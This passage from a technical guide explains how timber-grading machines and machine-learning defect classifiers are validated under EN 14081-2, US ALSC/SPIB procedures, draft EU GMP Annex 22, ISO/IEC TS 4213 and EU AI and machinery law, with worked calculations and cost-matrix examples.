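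Suppose a sawmill uses a camera and a classifier to reject structural boards with oversized knots, and a second machine then measures each board's stiffness. The mill decides that at most 3 boards in 10,000 may leave with an oversized knot. About 3% of its boards have one, and the mill believes the stiffness machine catches half of those the classifier misses. The classifier can therefore miss at most 2% of the boards with oversized knots, because 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0003.

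| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The main danger is a weak board in a building, and the stiffness machine catches half of the classifier's misses | Hazard analysis and a joint test of both machines |
| Requirements | A 2% miss rate is low enough for every supplier and season | The calculation above, with the share of oversized knots measured for each supplier |
| Data | The images represent production, and their reference grades are sound | Agreement study, records of each log and batch, list of excluded images |
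| Learning | The developer chose the model without using the test boards | Log of every setting and seed tried |
| Verification | The miss rate is at most 2% | No more than 5 misses on 523 independent boards with oversized knots |
| Deployment | The installed line performs as the tested one did | Known defective boards every shift, and limits on speed and brightness |

The first row is probably the weakest. Both machines may have trouble with the same boards, such as those with a knot near the end. If the stiffness machine caught only 10% of the classifier's misses, 5.4 boards in 10,000 would leave with an oversized knot, even though the classifier had passed its own fixed test. A reviewer should therefore look for the claim that would do the most damage if it were false, and ask for evidence both for and against it.

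### How Europe tests strength-grading machines

Structural timber has one of the most developed fixed tests. Under the European standard EN 14081-2, a laboratory breaks a sample of boards, and an engineer uses the results to set the grading machine's thresholds. The machine sorts boards into strength classes such as C16 and C24. The number is the bending strength, in newtons per square millimetre, that about 95% of the boards in the class must exceed. Each class also has a minimum average stiffness and a density that about 95% of the boards must exceed.

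These strength-grading requirements apply to a group of boards as a whole, unlike those for the appearance grading described so far. A group can meet them even if one board is weak.

*Some Thresholds for Grading British Grown Spruce to Optimised Strength Classes*, by Ridley-Ellis, Adams and Lehneke, works through the calculation for 725 spruce boards from the United Kingdom and Ireland. A machine estimated each board's stiffness from its weight and the frequency at which it vibrated lengthwise. The laboratory then bent each board until it broke, with its worst defect in the middle. The machine's reading accounted for only about 35% of the variation in strength. Such a machine can still pass, because the engineer raises the threshold until the boards above it are strong enough as a group.

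The resulting settings apply only to spruce from those two countries, in thicknesses from 34 to 83 mm and widths from 90 to 165 mm. The timber must be above freezing, with an average moisture content between 10% and 20%. A separate visual check must cover rot, cracks, distortion and insect damage, which the machine doesn't assess.

The revised standard requires at least 450 boards in at least four groups. The settings have to work for each group separately, though a group may fall slightly short of the full requirements, so a single board can have a lot of influence. In tests by Ridley-Ellis and colleagues, the machine recorded twice the correct value for one board, and they kept the reading because such mistakes also happen in production. The highest of their four custom grades included 24% of the boards under the previous rules. Under the revised rules, the misread board forced them to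 raise the threshold, and the share fell to 18%.

### The cost matrix

Under EN 14081-2, the engineer also compares the machine's grades with an ideal sorting, which uses the laboratory results to put as many boards as possible in the highest grade, then as many as possible in the next. The table below counts the 725 boards by their ideal grade and the grade the machine gave them under the previous rules. It covers one pair of the custom grades, the higher slightly better than C24 and the lower slightly better than C16.

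| Ideal grade | Machine: higher | Machine: lower | Machine: reject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Higher | 157 | 139 | 0 |
| Lower | 16 | 305 | 0 |
| Reject | 1 | 100 | 7 |
| Total | 174 | 544 | 7 |

Each kind of mistake has a weight, which for upgraded boards depends on the strength and stiffness of the grades. The engineer multiplies the number of boards by the weight and divides by the total number the machine put in that grade:

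- Lower graded as higher: 16 × 1.87 / 174 = 0.17
- Reject graded as higher: 1 × 3.61 / 174 = 0.02
- Reject graded as lower: 100 × 1.11 / 544 = 0.20

Under the previous rules, none of these figures could exceed 0.20, so these settings only just passed. The 139 downgraded boards give a figure of 0.29, but the standard sets no limit on downgrades. According to Edinburgh Napier University's *EN 14081-2 update (machine grading)* (2017), an earlier draft of the revision applied the 0.20 limit to downgrades too, which made the check impossible to pass.

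The draft that went to a final vote in 2018 raised the limit for upgraded boards to 0.40. Ridley-Ellis and colleagues show the effect on the common combination of C24 and C16. To meet the old limit, they had to raise the C16 threshold until the machine rejected 6% of the boards, compared with 1% under the new limit. The figure for rejects graded as C16 rose to 0.26, but both grades still met their strength, stiffness and density requirements.

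### Why "incorrectly upgraded" is misleading

The machine accepted 101 of the 108 boards that the ideal sorting rejected, but these boards are wrongly graded only if the mill wants as many boards as possible in the highest grade. Dan Ridley-Ellis, who wrote Edinburgh Napier University's account of the revision and signs most of the approvals of machine settings, calls the term for them, "incorrectly upgraded", hugely misleading.

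Suppose six boards have stiffnesses of 12, 11, 10, 9, 7 and 6. The higher grade requires an average of at least 11, and the lower grade an average of at least 8.

| | Higher grade | Lower grade | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal sorting | 12, 11, 10 (average 11) | 9, 7 (average 8) | 6 |
| Machine | 12, 11 (average 11.5) | 10, 9, 7, 6 (average 8) | None |

The ideal sorting puts the board with a stiffness of 10 in the higher grade, so the lower grade can't include the weakest board, with a stiffness of 6, and still meet its requirements. The machine puts the 10 in the lower grade, where it offsets the 6. The cost matrix counts the 6 as incorrectly upgraded, although both grades meet their requirements and the mill sells all six boards.

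The higher limit does not allow weaker timber, because the requirements for each grade stay the same. The matrix mainly shows how well the machine sorts. It doesn't measure money lost, and a mill can't use it in place of the cost calculations described earlier.

### The current edition and its open questions

The 2018 edition is current, according to the European standards body CEN. CEN's committee page lists approved settings up to June 2026. DIN's *Timber structures* (2018), the German publication of this edition, lists the cost matrix in its contents as a compulsory annex. The final vote allowed only editorial comments, so the published limit should be the same as the draft's, 0.40.

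Even a fixed test needs some judgement. Edinburgh Napier University says that only a few specialists could use the previous edition, and that they had to read it alongside a list of committee decisions. The latest list, CEN's *TG1 Decisions* (2024), requires every report to include the cost calculation for upgraded boards. It also allows the committee to set a narrower range of board sizes than the standard permits if safety requires it.

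A new machine needs a repeatability check. As of December 2024, the committee had not decided whether a machine needs another one when the model that produces its readings changes substantially, or what "substantially" means. It had also noted the need for a way to record software versions. The undecided question matters a great deal for learned graders, because retraining a neural network changes its weights but not the scanner, and a supplier could plausibly argue that this is a substantial change or that it isn't.

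The 2018 edition also introduced adaptive settings, which use the machine's recent readings to adjust its thresholds as the incoming timber changes. Some people involved in the revision asked whether adaptive settings had been shown to be safe, and the committee planned a background document to justify them. The acceptance tests in the German machine-vision guideline are unsuitable for adaptive systems like these.

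### The American route

In the United States, a lumber-grading machine needs approval, and each mill then has to qualify its own production. NIST's softwood lumber standard, PS 20-25, took effect in January 2025. It is voluntary but becomes enforceable when a building code or sales contract adopts it. Machine-graded lumber also has to comply with standards approved under the American Lumber Standard Committee's (ALSC) *Machine Graded Lumber Policy*. ALSC's Board of Review approves the machines and accredits independent agencies to supervise mills. According to ALSC's *Lumber Program*, the 25 accredited agencies work with about 900 mills.

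The approvals come with operating limits. ALSC's *Grading Machines Approved by the Board of Review*, updated in April 2026, limits one Swedish machine to 120 pieces a minute and to timber warmer than −20 °C. Between −20 °C and −10 °C, the mill must reduce the machine's readings by 2%. The list gives no error rates, so a buyer can't use it to compare machines.

The mill's own tests are more informative. The Southern Pine Inspection Bureau's *Procedures for Mechanically Graded Lumber* (2026) sets them for mills under the bureau. For each size and grade, the mill loads at least 53 pieces to a fixed level, and no more than one may break before reaching it. Stiffness has separate limits.

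This test is fairly lenient by itself. A grade's strength value is meant to be the level that 5% of pieces fall below. If 5% of a mill's pieces would fail the loading test, a sample of 53 would pass about 25% of the time. The mill can also extend the sample to 78, 102 or 125 pieces, with two, three or four failures allowed. If it used every extension, it would pass about 40% of the time. To keep the risk of passing such a mill at 5%, as in the earlier examples, a single test with one failure allowed would need 93 pieces.

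Checks during production make up for some of this. The mill tests four samples of five pieces in each of the first three shifts after qualification, then at least five pieces in every four to five hours of production. A single sample of five can easily miss a change. If the share of weak pieces doubled from 5% to 10%, the chance of finding at least one would rise only from 23% to 41%. The mill therefore uses a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations across samples so that a lasting change eventually pushes the total past a limit.

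When that happens, the mill has to hold the lumber, check the equipment and test more pieces. It may raise the grading threshold by up to 3% and test again. If it changes the threshold by more than 3%, it must remove the grade marks from the held lumber and qualify that size and grade again. The 3% rule suits a machine that compares a stiffness reading with a threshold. A retrained neural network has no obvious equivalent, because a small change in its weights can greatly change how it grades some boards.

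### Automated visual grading

A camera-based lumber grader usually applies the written visual rules, such as limits on knot size, without measuring strength. SPIB's *Visually Graded Lumber vs. Machine Graded Lumber* calls these systems visual grading machines and says that mills often combine them with machines that measure stiffness or density.

PS 20-25 recognises "machine application of visual grading rules" as a way to grade structural lumber, alongside grading by people. It also requires the Board of Review to approve mechanical grading equipment and methods. ALSC's approved list includes a strength-grading system with an automated visual grader, GradeScan, which the Board approved in 2011 for speeds up to 3,000 feet a minute.

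However, automated visual grading doesn't seem to have a public accuracy test of its own. Machines are held to the same limits on knots and other defects as human graders, and to the same 95% rule for disputed lumber described earlier. That rule applies to lumber that has already been graded, and doesn't require a miss rate for each type of defect or a new test for each version of the software. A mill that buys a learned visual grader for structural lumber should ask its supervising agency which tests apply, and whether a model update counts as a change of equipment.

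### Drug manufacturing and Annex 22

The most specific rules for machine-learning classifiers are in Annex 22, a proposed addition to the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. The European Commission published a draft for consultation in July 2025, and the final wording may differ. The draft covers models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and models that keep learning in use from critical applications.

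Under the draft, a manufacturer has to set its acceptance criteria before testing, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The manufacturer therefore needs to know how well its inspectors perform, which many plants have never measured. A shadow trial or a Knapp test could provide the figure.

Matching the existing process may be a low standard. In the invented shadow trial described earlier, the graders missed 41% of defective boards, so a classifier that missed 40% would count as an improvement. A classifier can also miss fewer defective boards but reject more good ones, as the one in that trial did. The manufacturer should decide beforehand which figures have to match or improve, and by how much.

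The draft's rules on test data cover many of the problems described in earlier sections:

- The test data must represent the full range of intended use, including important subgroups, and be large enough for the results to be reliable.
- The manufacturer has to verify the reference labels and justify any data it leaves out.
- Items used in the final test should not have been used in training, which for a sawmill would mean splitting images by board.
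- People with access to the test data should not train the model. If a small company can't separate the roles, a colleague without that access has to work alongside them.

The draft also covers leaving uncertain items undecided and monitoring for changes in the input data after release. It doesn't set a minimum number of test items or a maximum miss rate, so two manufacturers could both comply after running tests of very different strength.

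### Measuring classifiers under ISO/IEC 4213

ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, covers how to measure and report a classifier's performance in any industry. It defines measures such as the confusion matrix, precision, recall and the ROC curve, and describes statistical tests for comparing classifiers, including McNemar's test. It also addresses the quality of reference labels and leakage between training and test data. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor that also covers other tasks, such as predicting numbers and grouping similar items.

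The specification sets no minimum performance, so a classifier that misses half of all defects can comply if its supplier measures and reports the results properly. The specification is mainly useful to a mill in a contract, where it can prevent arguments about what "95% accuracy" means. The mill still has to add its own limits, sample sizes and defect types.

### When EU law on AI and machinery applies

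Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify through product safety if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The listed laws cover machinery and medical devices but not construction products. A classifier that grades boards for knots or stain would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk class, even if the boards end up in a roof.

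The other route to high-risk status is a list of sensitive uses, which includes monitoring and evaluating workers. A mill that used its classifier's results to rate individual graders could be covered, although the same software would not be high-risk if it only sorted boards. Comparing a whole shift with the classifier in a shadow trial is less likely to count, but the mill should avoid keeping scores for named people unless it has taken legal advice.

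The Act originally set these duties to apply from August 2026 for the sensitive uses and August 2027 for products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. An inspection line has conveyors, gates and other moving parts, so its manufacturer must meet the general safety requirements whether or not the line uses AI. When a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, stricter rules apply and an outside body must assess it. Stopping the conveyor when a camera detects a worker's hand is a safety function, but rejecting a knotty board is not. A supplier that uses one camera system for both should keep the two functions separate, because the safety function could bring the whole system under the stricter rules.

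For structural timber, EN 14081 therefore has a more direct effect on a grading system in Europe than the AI Act does.

### Evidence that no rule requires

| Evidence | EN 14081-2 | SPIB procedures | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest test | 450 boards | 53 pieces per size and grade | No fixed number |
| Source of the correct result | Bending boards until they break | Loading pieces to a fixed level | Verified labels |
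| Separate results | Each group of boards | Each size and grade | Important subgroups |
| Comparison with the process replaced | No | No | Yes |
| Spread between training runs | No | No | No |

None of these rules seems to require a developer to train the classifier several times and report how much the results vary. ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes tests that could help analyse this variation, but a supplier can follow it with a single trained model. The repeatability check in EN 14081-2 concerns the readings of one finished machine. A network could give a board the same grade on every pass even if it was the best of 20 training runs by chance.

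This omission matters mainly when a supplier retrains the classifier regularly. Fully testing every new version would largely make up for it, but it isn't always clear when a new version needs a test, as the open question in the European committee shows.

The rules for timber also don't require evidence of how often a mill's inspectors agree with each other, or how many defects a reviewer misses on boards the classifier sends for checking. Breaking a board measures its strength without relying on inspectors' judgment, but there is no such test for stain or an ugly knot. A buyer who wants this evidence has to ask for it in the contract, preferably before the supplier trains the classifier.
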